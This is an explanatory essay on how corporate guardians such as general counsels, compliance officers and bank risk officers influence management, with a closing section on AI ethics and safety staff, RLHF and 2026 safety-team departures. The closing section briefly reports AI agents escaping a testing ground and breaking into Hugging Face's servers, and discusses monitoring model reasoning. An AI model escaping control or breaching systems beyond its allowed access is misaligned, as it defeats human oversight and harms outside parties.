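In the same interview, Heineman said that in almost 20 years at General Electric he never had to tell the chief executive "You can't do this". He thought the key was to be credible, slow the discussion down and bring in other points of view. He may have stopped many bad plans before anyone was committed to them, his chief executives may never have proposed anything terrible, or he may not have noticed when they did. We can't tell which of these happened just from the fact that he never had to say no.

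One of the better-documented successes comes from a government department. In December 2002 the US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, approved harsh methods for interrogating prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, protested to the Pentagon's general counsel without success. In January 2003 Mora brought him a draft memo arguing that the methods could amount to torture, and said he would sign it that day unless the Pentagon suspended them. Rumsfeld suspended them the same day.

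Mora's threat gave the Pentagon's leaders a reason to act, because a signed memo would have proved that they had been warned. He succeeded only in part, because Rumsfeld approved a new list of methods in April, after other government lawyers had given more permissive advice. The public learned about Mora's part because he described it for a Navy inquiry in 2004, after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had become a scandal. Without that scandal, his account might never have come out.

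A company lawyer's success is even less likely to become public. If the general counsel in the hospital case talks the sales chief out of using the distributor, no official takes a bribe, so no prosecutor investigates. The company has no reason to announce that its sales chief nearly paid a bribe, and the lawyer can't disclose it because she owes the company confidentiality.

Legal privilege keeps advice private even after some disasters. Every page of Valukas's report carried a notice that it was privileged, and the public could read it only because the company released it. In Britain, the Post Office gave up some of its privilege for the public inquiry. But *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026) reports that the regulators investigating the Post Office's lawyers want evidence beyond what the inquiry covered.

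In September 2026 the High Court ruled in a different case that the solicitors' regulator can't force anyone to hand over privileged material. The regulator has permission to seek an appeal directly to the Supreme Court. The barristers' regulator can't compel anyone to provide any evidence. Lawyers may therefore be unable to prove that they gave good advice which managers ignored, or may escape discipline for bad advice.

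### The trouble with studying only failures

If investigators found that most scandals involved a general counsel close to management, it would sound like strong evidence against closeness. But most companies have a general counsel who is close to management. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 companies do, and that 1% of these have a scandal. The other 100 companies keep their lawyers at a distance, and 2% of them have a scandal. (All these numbers are invented.)

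| | Companies | Scandals |
|---|---|---|
| General counsel close to management | 900 | 9 |
| General counsel at a distance | 100 | 2 |

A close general counsel would then appear in 9 of the 11 scandals (82%), even though companies with a close general counsel were half as likely as the others to have a scandal. Someone who read only about the scandals would recommend keeping lawyers at a distance. If distance caused the others' higher scandal rate, following that advice would double the risk at the 900 companies with a close general counsel.

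Aier and colleagues looked at almost 20,000 yearly observations of companies and found that one person was both general counsel and corporate secretary in 80% of them. Companies that combined the jobs were about 4 percentage points less likely to face a shareholder lawsuit, a reduction of 37% relative to the average. Heinen held both jobs, and her case, taken alone, seems to support separating them, as some governance experts recommend.

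The Apple case alone would not lead a reader to expect this result. The result held only where the board had a high proportion of independent directors, and it doesn't prove that combining the jobs prevents lawsuits, since companies choose how to divide the work.

Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. The 2010 letter to Strother looks alarming now, but a general counsel at a large bank receives many angry letters, and most of them don't describe a problem involving thousands of employees. To judge how badly he did, we would need to know how many equally alarming letters turned out to be wrong. The OCC had reason to emphasise the warnings because it was prosecuting him. It had also supervised the bank throughout, and Russ Anderson suggested that its attitude hardened once people began questioning its supervision.

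A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. If the directors were right about Russ Anderson, a guardian's access to a business doesn't guarantee that the board hears about its problems, and if the OCC was right about Julian, a direct line to the board doesn't guarantee it either. These cases don't show how often such guardians fail, or how many bad plans others in the same position have stopped.

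## Which arrangements protect the guardian role?

Wells Fargo's chief auditor could go straight to a committee of the board, yet the OCC accused him of failing to raise the sales misconduct adequately. One case can't show whether access to the board usually helps. Researchers have tested some of the arrangements meant to protect guardians by comparing many companies, but the case for others rests almost entirely on argument.

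### Approving executives' trades

Executives often know before other investors whether their company is about to report good or bad results. American law forbids them to trade on important information that the public doesn't have. Many companies also make them ask the general counsel before each trade.

Suppose the software company's finance chief learns on Wednesday that the hospital contract will probably fall through, and on Thursday he wants to sell $1 million of his shares. Under such a policy, he has to ask the general counsel, who also knows about the contract and can refuse.

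In *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades*, Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor (2011) studied companies whose insider trading policies they could read. Of these companies, 80% required the general counsel to approve insiders' trades. After adjusting for risk, insiders' trades earned 0.03% a day where approval wasn't required and lost 0.01% a day where it was. Over 180 days the difference adds up to 7.2%, or $72,000 on a trade of $1 million. Insiders' purchases also predicted whether later profits would surprise investors, but only where approval wasn't required.

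A written rule did much less without someone to approve trades. Companies usually restrict trading around the announcement of results, for 48 days on average, but 24% of insiders' trades took place in these periods. Those trades were more profitable than trades at other times, earning 0.06% a day. Trades in these periods that the general counsel had approved lost 0.01% a day, a difference of 12.6 percentage points over 180 days.

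Jagolinzer and colleagues found that the approval requirement was more common at companies where insiders had a bigger information advantage over other investors, so a lack of private information to exploit doesn't seem to explain the result. The result also held when they matched companies on this advantage. Insiders at companies with the requirement had not made lower trading profits in earlier periods, so these companies don't seem to have always had more scrupulous executives.

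This is good evidence, but the comparison group was probably small. Law Department Management Blog's *General counsel make a difference in corporate governance, specifically insider trading* says a 2008 draft used the policies of 260 companies, and a fifth of those is only about 50. A company could also have introduced other controls along with the approval rule. The results don't show how often general counsels refused, since an executive who expects a refusal may never ask.

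The general counsel seems to have restrained people who could damage her career, which we would not expect from the dependence argument. But approving trades is an unusually favourable task for a guardian. The executive must ask before trading, the rule is fairly clear, and any approval is on record under the general counsel's name. Refusing also costs the company no money, only the executive.

Refusing to approve the hospital contract could cost the company $40 million, and she has three days to establish facts that the sales chief may not know himself. He could also drop the distributor from the contract and hire the distributor under a separate agreement too small to need her approval. She would still have the power to approve contracts, but it would be useless unless somebody checked which agreements never reached her.

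### The lawyer in the boardroom

Every American state requires a company to have a corporate secretary, who prepares the board's meetings, attends them and writes the minutes. A general counsel who is also the secretary can warn the directors without asking the chief executive for a place on the agenda. But the chief executive has usually hired her, and she has to inform the board about legal work she runs herself. In *An examination of legal risk* (Aier, Hopkins and Shirley, 2024), one lawyer with both jobs said it would be easy to "cover his tracks" by misinforming the board.

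Their research covers 2003 to 2019. Of the nearly 20,000 yearly observations, 12,179 had the data needed for the main tests. Adjusting for company size, industry, the lawyer's pay rank and other differences reduced the gap in shareholder lawsuits from about 4 percentage points to 3.2, still roughly 30% of the average rate. Penalties from regulators were 38% lower, though in an earlier version by Aier and colleagues this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

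The other tests give a less tidy picture:

| Comparison | Shareholder lawsuits | Violations found by regulators | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies, adjusted for their differences | Fewer | No clear difference | Lower |
| Closely matched companies | Fewer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Companies that combined the jobs, over the next three years | No clear change | Fewer | Lower |
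| Companies that separated the jobs, over the next three years | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The evidence that having one person in both jobs prevents legal trouble is inconsistent, because lawsuits improve in one kind of test and violations in another. Only 105 companies combined the jobs during the period and 57 separated them, so chance could explain much of the inconsistency. Violations fell by about 15 percentage points after companies combined the jobs, but given the standard error, the true drop could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 points. Companies might also have combined the jobs as part of a wider clean-up, which could itself have reduced violations.

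Aier and colleagues found significant benefits only at companies whose share of independent directors was above the median for their industry. This is plausible, because a warning does little good if directors won't question the chief executive, but the evidence is weak. Combined companies were 3.4 points less likely to be sued if they had more independent boards and 2.6 points less likely if they had less independent ones. Only the first figure is statistically significant, but the difference between the two is small enough to be due to chance.

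Fewer lawsuits could also result from better paperwork. Shareholders sued Walt Disney after its board approved a $140 million severance package for Michael Ovitz, who had worked there for about a year, and the court criticised how poorly the company had documented the decision. A lawyer who writes the minutes knows what a court will look for, and records written with this in mind would protect the directors even if the lawyer had no effect on what they decided.

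In about 5% of the observations, the finance chief was also the secretary. These companies corrected their published accounts less often, but the difference came entirely from minor corrections. Serious corrections, including those due to fraud or investigations, were no less common. Someone close to management who informs the board may therefore be good at catching honest mistakes but not at stopping deliberate misstatements. However, the finance chief is hardly a neutral guardian of the accounts, and serious corrections are too rare for us to learn much about them from this test.

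Another way to keep a guardian independent is to replace her every few years, before she gets too comfortable. American auditing rules require this for the partner who leads a company's audit. But in a 2014 review of the research, which Aier and colleagues cite, DeFond and Zhang concluded that most studies found better audits when the partner had stayed longer. A new partner may notice problems the previous one overlooked, but first has to learn which parts of the accounts to examine.

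### Keeping compliance away from the lawyers

Access to the board doesn't determine who supervises the compliance officer day to day. In November 2023 the inspector general of the US health department advised healthcare companies to keep compliance separate from the legal department. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *OIG Compliance Program Guidance*, the compliance officer should report to the chief executive or the board, and should neither run nor report to the legal or finance department. She also shouldn't give legal or financial advice or supervise anyone who does.

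Arnold & Porter's *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) calls this a longstanding position that the inspector general now states more strongly. The guidance covers hospitals, laboratories, drug makers and others, but it isn't binding, according to Law360's *HHS Publishes New Federal Compliance Guidelines*. Many companies elsewhere do the opposite, since most chief legal officers in the 2026 survey oversaw compliance.

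In the hospital case, if the compliance officer works for the general counsel, she can put the commission on hold on Wednesday and her boss can release it on Thursday night to meet the deadline. If she reports to the board, the general counsel would have to persuade her or take the disagreement to the directors.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) guides prosecutors in deciding whether to charge a company and on what terms to settle. An earlier version of the criteria includes questions about how compliance staff compare with other departments in pay, rank, resources and access to decision makers, how many of them leave, and whether they report directly to anyone on the board. A company with good answers may get a better settlement, so it has a reason to care about these questions even though no law prescribes the answers.

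The 2024 revision also stressed that compliance staff need access to data (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Key Updates to the DOJ's Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, 2024). Such access could matter more than the reporting line. A compliance officer who can search the payment records herself can learn about a distributor without first winning the sales chief's trust and waiting for him to mention it over lunch. She would still find out late if the company had promised the money but not yet paid it.

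Prosecutors were still using the criteria in July 2026, according to WLF (2026), and they also ask whether a company has learned from misconduct at similar companies. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* reports that the department still expects effective compliance programmes under its 2026 enforcement policy.

### Griffith's case for the legal department

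Sean Griffith, a law professor at Fordham, disagrees with the government on this. In *Agency, Authority, and Compliance* (2020), he argued that compliance officers should report to the general counsel. The general counsel would decide what the law requires, and the compliance officers would work out how to follow it.

Griffith traces compliance officers' power to the government. Companies employ them largely because prosecutors and regulators reward or demand compliance programmes. In an extreme case, the Chinese telecoms company ZTE agreed in 2018 to hire compliance coordinators selected by the US Department of Commerce and answerable to it for ten years. Griffith thinks ordinary compliance officers are in a milder version of the same position. They serve both the company and the government, and can cite one when the other calls them to account.

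This makes compliance officers likely to do whatever regulators suggest. Griffith cites a study that found compliance officers often fail to distinguish binding rules from guidance, which is only the regulator's opinion. To make a binding rule, an American agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and weigh costs against benefits, but it can issue guidance without taking these steps. If compliance officers treat guidance as law, Griffith argues, regulators gain powers that Congress never gave them. A general counsel is more likely to ask whether following the guidance is worth the cost to shareholders.

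Suppose some guidance recommends checking who owns every distributor. A compliance officer might order 3,000 checks, including some on low-risk firms such as a supplier of printer paper. A general counsel might check only the 200 distributors that deal with foreign officials, and spend some of the savings on making those checks thorough. Griffith's arrangement would then guard the company better and cost less.

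But he assumes that the general counsel will judge the matter from the company's point of view. Heineman, Kim and Bainbridge all worried that she takes the chief executive's point of view, because the chief executive can usually have her removed. Some of the things Griffith objects to also make a guardian independent. A compliance officer who is a little afraid of the regulator has a reason to resist the sales chief. Her fear may lead her to require too many checks on printer paper, but it may also lead her to insist on a check that the sales chief wants to skip.

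Griffith says that the effects of compliance reforms are unknown and largely untested, which weakens his own proposal as much as the case for separating compliance from legal. None of these sources compares violations at companies that separate the two departments with violations at companies that don't. A company could also let the general counsel direct the compliance officer's daily work but allow only the board to dismiss the officer or cut her pay. The general counsel could still decide which checks are worthwhile, but would find it harder to punish an officer who goes to the directors.

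### Strong risk officers at banks

Bank risk officers do a related job, and the evidence on them is better. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored large American banking groups on how strong and independent their risk management was. A bank scored higher if, for example, it had a chief risk officer who was among its best-paid executives and whose pay was high relative to the chief executive's. The score also reflected how active and experienced the board's risk committee was.

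Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. They also had less tail risk, meaning that their shares lost less on the worst days. Between 1995 and 2010, a high score in one year also went with less tail risk in the next.

Because Ellul and Yerramilli scored the banks beforehand, the results can't come from banks that strengthened risk management after making losses. But a cautious chief executive might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the results would reflect the chief executive's caution rather than the officer's influence. The researchers tried to adjust for this statistically, but they couldn't assign risk officers to banks at random.

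Their score counts high pay as a sign of a strong guardian, whereas Hopkins and colleagues saw it as a possible threat to a general counsel's independence. In these banks high pay went with less risk, which may mean that the standing it brings mattered more than any loss of independence. The study doesn't show that such banks broke fewer laws, and a bank that is very careful about its mortgages can still open accounts that customers never asked for.

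### Reporting up the ladder

Lawmakers can also require lawyers to report violations. After Enron, Congress used Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to make the SEC set standards for lawyers who represent listed companies. Under the SEC's "up the ladder" rule, a lawyer who finds evidence of a serious violation must report it to the company's top lawyer or chief executive. If they don't respond properly, the lawyer must go to the board's audit committee or another group of directors.

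The duty could help a lawyer who wants to object but fears seeming disloyal, because she can tell the sales chief that she has no choice, much as a compliance officer can blame the form. This only works if he believes her, and the SEC's enforcement record gives him little reason to. The Regulatory Review's *Erroneous Legal Advice as a Corporate Asset* notes that the agency has never brought a case against a lawyer for breaking the rule.

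The same article summarises a critique by the law professor Carliss Chatman, who thinks the rule misunderstands how lawyers and companies work. The duty depends on the lawyer's own judgement that something is wrong, and it assumes a traditional hierarchy with someone suitable at the top. Lawyers who report have little protection. Chatman argues that these flaws encourage lawyers to avoid learning about fraud.

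If the general counsel looks up the distributor and finds the official's brother, she has to either fight the chief executive or breach her duty. If she never looks, she may have nothing to report, so the rule gives her a reason not to look even if she is curious. Chatman predicts this from lawyers' incentives, and nobody seems to have counted how many lawyers avoid looking because of the rule. The prediction is most convincing for a lawyer who already suspects something, because one who suspects nothing isn't aware of anything to avoid.

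Investors' reactions to the law are hard to interpret. According to the article, Dhruv Aggarwal found that companies with longer-serving general counsels gained more in share value than others while Congress considered and passed the law. These companies then gave their general counsels unusually large pay rises. Aggarwal suggests that investors may have expected loyal lawyers to ignore misconduct and so spare the company from investigations. Investors may also have thought that an experienced lawyer would cope better with a complicated new law.

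### Personal liability

One answer to Chatman's problem is to make ignorance risky as well. McDonald's shareholders sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, accusing him of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. In January 2023 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many American company disputes, held in that case that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather the information they need in their own area, and to report warning signs upwards.

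The ruling let the claim go forward without deciding whether Fairhurst had breached his duty. It is relevant to other guardians because the court said a chief compliance officer would probably have to watch over the whole company. A guardian who deliberately avoids asking about distributors could now be breaching her own duty to the company, even if she never learns who owns them.

The threshold for breaching the duty is high, because shareholders have to show that the officer acted in bad faith. A general counsel who suspected a bribe and chose not to investigate would meet it, but one who sincerely thought the commission was a small matter would not. The experiments on advocacy suggest that many biased advisers are sincere.

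Regulators have gone after compliance officers personally, though Griffith calls such cases rare. The US Treasury sought a $1 million penalty and a financial industry ban against a compliance officer at the money-transfer company MoneyGram. The brokerage industry's regulator fined and suspended another at Brown Brothers Harriman for failing to detect possible money laundering. More often, companies replace their compliance staff after an investigation, and HSBC took back some of its compliance staff's pay.

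The threat could make a guardian more careful, but also more defensive. She might refuse every unfamiliar distributor, or write a long email that protects her if anything goes wrong but doesn't stop the payment. Good people might decline the job. None of these sources measures how often any of this happens.

The closest thing to a test is Black and colleagues' finding that companies with powerful general counsels became less cautious in their accounts when the companies were harder to sue. General counsels might not respond as sensibly to a threat against themselves, because a lawyer can reduce her own risk without reducing the company's.

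### Outside advisers

A company can also hire outsiders to check its compliance. Nearly every large law or accounting firm now sells compliance services, from designing channels for reporting misconduct to investigating it. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira argue that these advisers face high expectations but are rarely held responsible when compliance fails.

The managers who hire outside advisers don't always want them to be thorough. They may prefer an adviser who doesn't interfere with profitable business, and after a scandal they don't want one who traces the blame to them. Advisers want more work from the same clients, and Eckstein and Shapira think this leads them to seek a reputation for diligence with the public and for leniency with managers. They can maintain both because outsiders seldom learn what an adviser knew at the time.

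The sales chief can then say that a respected firm cleared the distributor, and the firm can say it relied on what the sales chief told it. Managers use the shareholders' money to buy what Eckstein and Shapira call "plausible deniability".

Lawsuits rarely break this circle. To win a suit against an adviser, shareholders generally have to show bad faith, and they can't get the internal documents they need to do so. Managers have the documents but don't want the adviser to embarrass them in court. American courts also apply the doctrine of *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault"), which stops a wrongdoer from suing someone who shared in the wrong. If a court treats the managers' misconduct as the company's own, the company can't recover from the adviser who missed it.

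The Regulatory Review describes a case in which legal advice protected the people who had arranged it. A Delaware judge found that a company's decision makers had contrived a "sham" legal opinion to justify buying out its investors, a deal reportedly worth $1.5 billion. But the company's founding documents let them prove good faith by showing that they had relied on a lawyer's advice, and Delaware's Supreme Court held that this protection still applied.

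Eckstein and Shapira would give companies credit for using outside experts only if the experts faced a real threat of liability, or at least had to be open about their work. They would also give shareholders better access to documents about that work, and cap damages so that advisers aren't too frightened to take the job. The proposals follow from an analysis of incentives and legal doctrine, which doesn't measure how often advisers go easy on their clients. An advisory firm that depends on no single client might be harder to pressure than a general counsel.

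It probably matters who hires the adviser. If the board's independent directors choose the firm, define its task and receive its report, the sales chief can't narrow the question to whether the distributor has a valid business licence. Outsiders whom managers don't pay may also help, since the suspicious accounting changes Yu and colleagues found largely disappeared at companies that many analysts followed.

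### Evidence for each arrangement

| Arrangement | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The general counsel approves insiders' trades | Jagolinzer and colleagues found much lower trading profits, even at similar companies | Fairly strong for trading, but untested for decisions like the hospital contract |
| The general counsel is also corporate secretary | Aier and colleagues found fewer lawsuits, but results for violations and penalties change with the test | Moderate for lawsuits, weak for the rest |
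| Compliance is separate from legal | Official guidance favours it and Griffith opposes it, without a comparison of results | Very weak on both sides |
| Senior and independent risk officers | Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management took less extreme risk | Moderate for banks' risks, indirect for breaking rules |
| Lawyers must report up the ladder | No SEC cases against lawyers, and Chatman's argument that the rule encourages ignorance | Very weak |
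| Guardians are personally liable | A few penalties, and Black and colleagues' finding that general counsels respond to the risk of lawsuits against the company | Weak and indirect |
| Outside advisers check compliance | Eckstein and Shapira analyse why managers may want lenient advisers | Plausible argument, no measured effect |

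## How have AI ethics and safety staff fared as helpers?

In the late 2010s, technology companies hired people to work on AI ethics. Unlike a general counsel who can refuse to approve an executive's trade, these staff could seldom refuse anything, so they had to persuade the product teams. Three studies published between 2019 and 2023 draw on interviews with them. Most interviewees worried about unfair or opaque systems, while today's AI safety staff also worry about models that escape human control. But both groups have had to raise unwelcome concerns with people who wanted to release something.

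### Ethics owners

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people at large companies with offices in California and also did fieldwork. They called the interviewees "ethics owners" because in Silicon Valley the owner of a project is the person responsible for it across the company. Nearly all said a main reason their job existed was outside pressure, which had grown after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's part in the 2016 American election.

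Ethics owners often told colleagues that ethics would lead to a better product. One said that ethics never makes money but can save a lot of it. A senior research leader explained that a review had to feel valuable to the people going through it, because it was optional and they would skip it if it seemed like a pointless roadblock.

Metcalf and colleagues thought this approach narrowed what ethics owners tried to change. Many limited themselves to what they believed the market would allow, and relied on checklists and bias-testing software, which product teams already knew how to use. Completing a checklist can give the impression that the ethics work is finished. That worry is reasonable, but a checklist that catches a few problems may still do more good than a deeper discussion that the product team doesn't attend.

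Suppose the software company from the hospital case builds a model that decides which patients get the earliest appointments. An ethics owner finds that it gives later appointments to patients who don't speak the local language. If better data would fix this, she can truthfully tell the product team that she is improving their product. That argument won't help her much if the hospitals shouldn't be using a model for this decision at all.

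### Volunteers

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All of them worked on fairness or related questions in real products, though 11 did so voluntarily, on top of their official jobs. More than half did this work alone.

Most interviewees described companies that acted only when journalists, regulators or the law forced them to. Some took advantage of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Another took screenshots of bad results and sent them to influential colleagues.

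Helping did sometimes bring influence. In several cases, employees volunteered to look for bias in models that were about to go into use, and the company set up a full-time team because of what they found. But some risked their careers to do it, and many had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews, where they might be marked down for neglecting their official jobs.

The interviewers also presented early results at a conference workshop. One recommendation from the workshop was to give people at several levels of a company the power to veto a product. People who had tried persuasion evidently didn't think it was enough. But the participants had chosen to attend a workshop on responsible AI, and product managers might have recommended something else.

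### "I'm here to help you make a better product"

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed of the three studies. It draws on 25 interviews, four of them with machine learning staff who didn't specialise in ethics, and about 40 hours spent at talks and other events in 2022. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers.

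Product teams were mostly friendly, but ethics staff lacked support from senior managers, who could have given them a budget, required early reviews or let them insist on changes. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support one colleague at a time. One woman, whom the study calls Kate, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams that she was there to help them make a better product. Compliance officers who avoid the word "ethics" use much the same tactic. Another member of the ethics staff, called Dave, found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person was in the room when he presented his results.

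These methods worked unevenly. Some teams welcomed advice, while others became defensive, or agreed with a criticism but said they wouldn't act on it. Ethics staff tended to put their effort into the teams that cared, and sometimes gave up on the rest. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the teams most likely to cause harm may have got the least help as a result.

Siva, one of the four outsiders, illustrates the difficulty ethics staff faced. A director at a large technology company, he said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. But academics had publicly criticised the company, including his part of it, several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

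Timing was another difficulty. Interviewees had good experiences when a team consulted them while still designing the product, which fits the access argument. But teams often came to them only after training the model, when any serious suggestion would delay the launch. One interviewee thought early contact would have prevented most of the resulting anger, but wondered why teams came so late. The teams may not have thought to ask earlier, or they may have preferred to ask when it was too late to change much.

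Ethics staff also had trouble proving their value in numbers. James, a doctoral student interning at a company that earned money from users' attention, had to show that the company would lose more by leaving a feature alone than by restricting it, but he never saw strong enough evidence. The company didn't ask for similar proof that the feature was harmless, so uncertainty always favoured launching it. Engineers, for their part, complained that ethics staff often couldn't tell them what score counted as fair, such as 80% or 85%.

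Good relationships were also easy to lose. James had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. An ethics researcher may have to rebuild trust after each reorganisation, while a general counsel can build it over ten years of lunches with the same sales chief.

Some interviewees did try to stop things. Sam, who later moved to a non-profit organisation, said it was risky to be loud about slowing a product down. Dave had started the ethics work at his previous company but left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch and have to act as a whistleblower without any protection. Even a well-connected helper may therefore leave before the company most needs him to object.

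The three studies include 68 interviews in total, and the interviewers found many participants through personal contacts. Several interviewers also worked on similar problems in the industry, which probably helped them win participants' trust but may have made them sympathetic to the complaints. The interviews date from before or around the time chatbots became the industry's main product. AI developers now have stronger commercial reasons to control how their models behave, which may have made some safety work easier to win support for.

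### Training from human feedback

Training from human feedback is the best example of safety work that product teams wanted. People judge a model's answers, and the developer uses these judgements to train a second model that predicts which answers people will like. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly.

Paul Christiano started working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI in 2017 because he thought it was a first step towards making more powerful systems safe. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most researchers then thought training with expensive human judgements was impractical. The first project worked surprisingly well. A team under Geoffrey Irving applied RLHF to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Some of its members later started using RLHF in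 OpenAI's products, and this work grew into a separate team. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, used RLHF and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later.

Christiano thinks the work helped safety in several ways. It let researchers study how the method fails in a real system instead of arguing about it, and it taught them how to turn a theory into something that works. Several more ambitious safety methods also use the same components. He also argues that it is hard to interest people in the method's subtler failures before anyone has built it. This resembles Heineman's view that managers take warnings better from someone who has helped them, though Christiano was mostly trying to convince other researchers.

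The method gained more influence than the people who developed it. Christiano doesn't describe any release that the team's usefulness helped it stop or delay. The researchers succeeded in what the lawyers' case calls the partner role, but his account doesn't show whether they became stronger guardians.

Christiano lists the main objections to the work and answers each:

| Objection | Christiano's answer |
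|---|---|
| It makes AI more useful and profitable, so dangerous systems arrive sooner | The effect was small, and others would have developed the method anyway |
| It hides problems, because models learn to avoid what looks bad and may still do what is bad | Researchers can still train models without it, and developers would otherwise use cruder fixes |
| It is less safe than training a model to imitate people | This is probably false, but only experiments can settle it |
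| The whole approach will fail with very powerful AI | This would be a strong objection if it were true, but nobody has shown that it is |

The second objection resembles the worry that managers can use lawyers' approval to make a doubtful plan look safe. A polite chatbot may similarly reassure people more than it should. Christiano's answer is fairly convincing if developers would have hidden the problems anyway, but less so if an obviously rude or dishonest model would have delayed a product. He thinks it unreasonably optimistic to expect superficial problems to force developers into deeper fixes.

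He also warned against treating all progress with human feedback as progress in safety. He thought researchers should be able to explain which important failure their work addresses. This is a useful test for any safety team that product teams like, because such a team can end up spending all its time improving the product.

### How much did it speed up AI?

In a footnote he added later, Christiano wildly guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. He thought it might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. (Three tenths of a percent of four years is about four days.)

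A critic, called Oliver in the footnote, thought the effect was much larger. He argued in the comments that human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released in 2020. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular mainly because it was built for conversation and easy to use, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were.

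OpenAI had released two models that offered a rough test. One had learned by copying good answers, and the other had also gone through full training from human feedback. Christiano said the second was better, but only modestly. Other commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that the two might also have learned from different data. The critic thought Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot showed that a chatbot couldn't be a viable product without training from human feedback, but he was relying on another reader's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

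The two sides were closer than they first seemed. The critic estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was 2–5% of it. The person replying, apparently Christiano, accepted that figure as plausible and guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT. The critic thought the extra money did three to five times as much as other AI investment to bring powerful AI closer, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

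All these numbers are guesses. Even if we knew the correct cost, we couldn't tell whether the work was worthwhile without also knowing how much safer it made later systems, which neither side tried to estimate.

Another commenter argued that safety researchers either made no difference by developing the method, because other people would have done it anyway, or sped up AI. The reply was that doing something earlier and in a different way still matters, and that any harm has to be compared with the benefits. This is right, but the dilemma does point to a problem with helping. The more a product team wants something, the more likely it is to develop it without the safety staff. Safety staff may therefore add the most by doing work the product team wouldn't choose, which is probably also the work that earns them the least goodwill.

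### Three dismissals at OpenAI

When Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021, Jan Leike took over his team, the safety team whose work was most useful to the company's products. Leike left in 2024, and The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) names him among the insiders who had already raised the alarm about AI, so leading that team evidently didn't settle his concerns.

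In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been close to important decisions, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had helped write the company's safety strategy, Wang had co-led its programme for making the case that a model is safe, and Balesni had tested models for misaligned behaviour. All three also worked on keeping models monitorable, so that people can follow the reasoning a model writes down before it acts.

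Two of the cases concern contact with outsiders. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable.

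Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers. They wrote that they had followed the norms of the time and that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation. Balesni said he had coordinated with board members and top executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang said that she had once had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, that the IT department had failed to remove her access when she asked, and that she had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

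OpenAI disputed this. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said the dismissals weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't publicly name the policies, so outsiders can't tell whether they were clear, as the company says, or unsettled, as the researchers say.

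The letter supports both sides of the argument about closeness. The researchers wrote that they could raise concerns and disagree openly until the week of their dismissal, and that they were among the people who investigated the company's worst known incident. They probably wouldn't have had that access as distant critics. But their good relations with senior people didn't save their jobs, and they feared that the colleagues they left behind would be afraid to speak.

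Some employees had already found that raising a concern internally wasn't enough. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which staff worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. As with the letters to Wells Fargo's general counsel, it would help to know how many similar warnings the company acted on.

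### Leaving Anthropic

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading AI company, not just Anthropic, to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. He says Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face partly through luck.

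If Benton is right, the problem is different from the one Kim described. Even if a safety researcher were independent, well liked and completely honest, and managers agreed with everything she said, they would still release the model if a competitor was about to release one. Neither helpfulness nor protection from dismissal would do much to prevent that. An outside evaluator that examines several companies might do more, though it has to persuade them to give it access.

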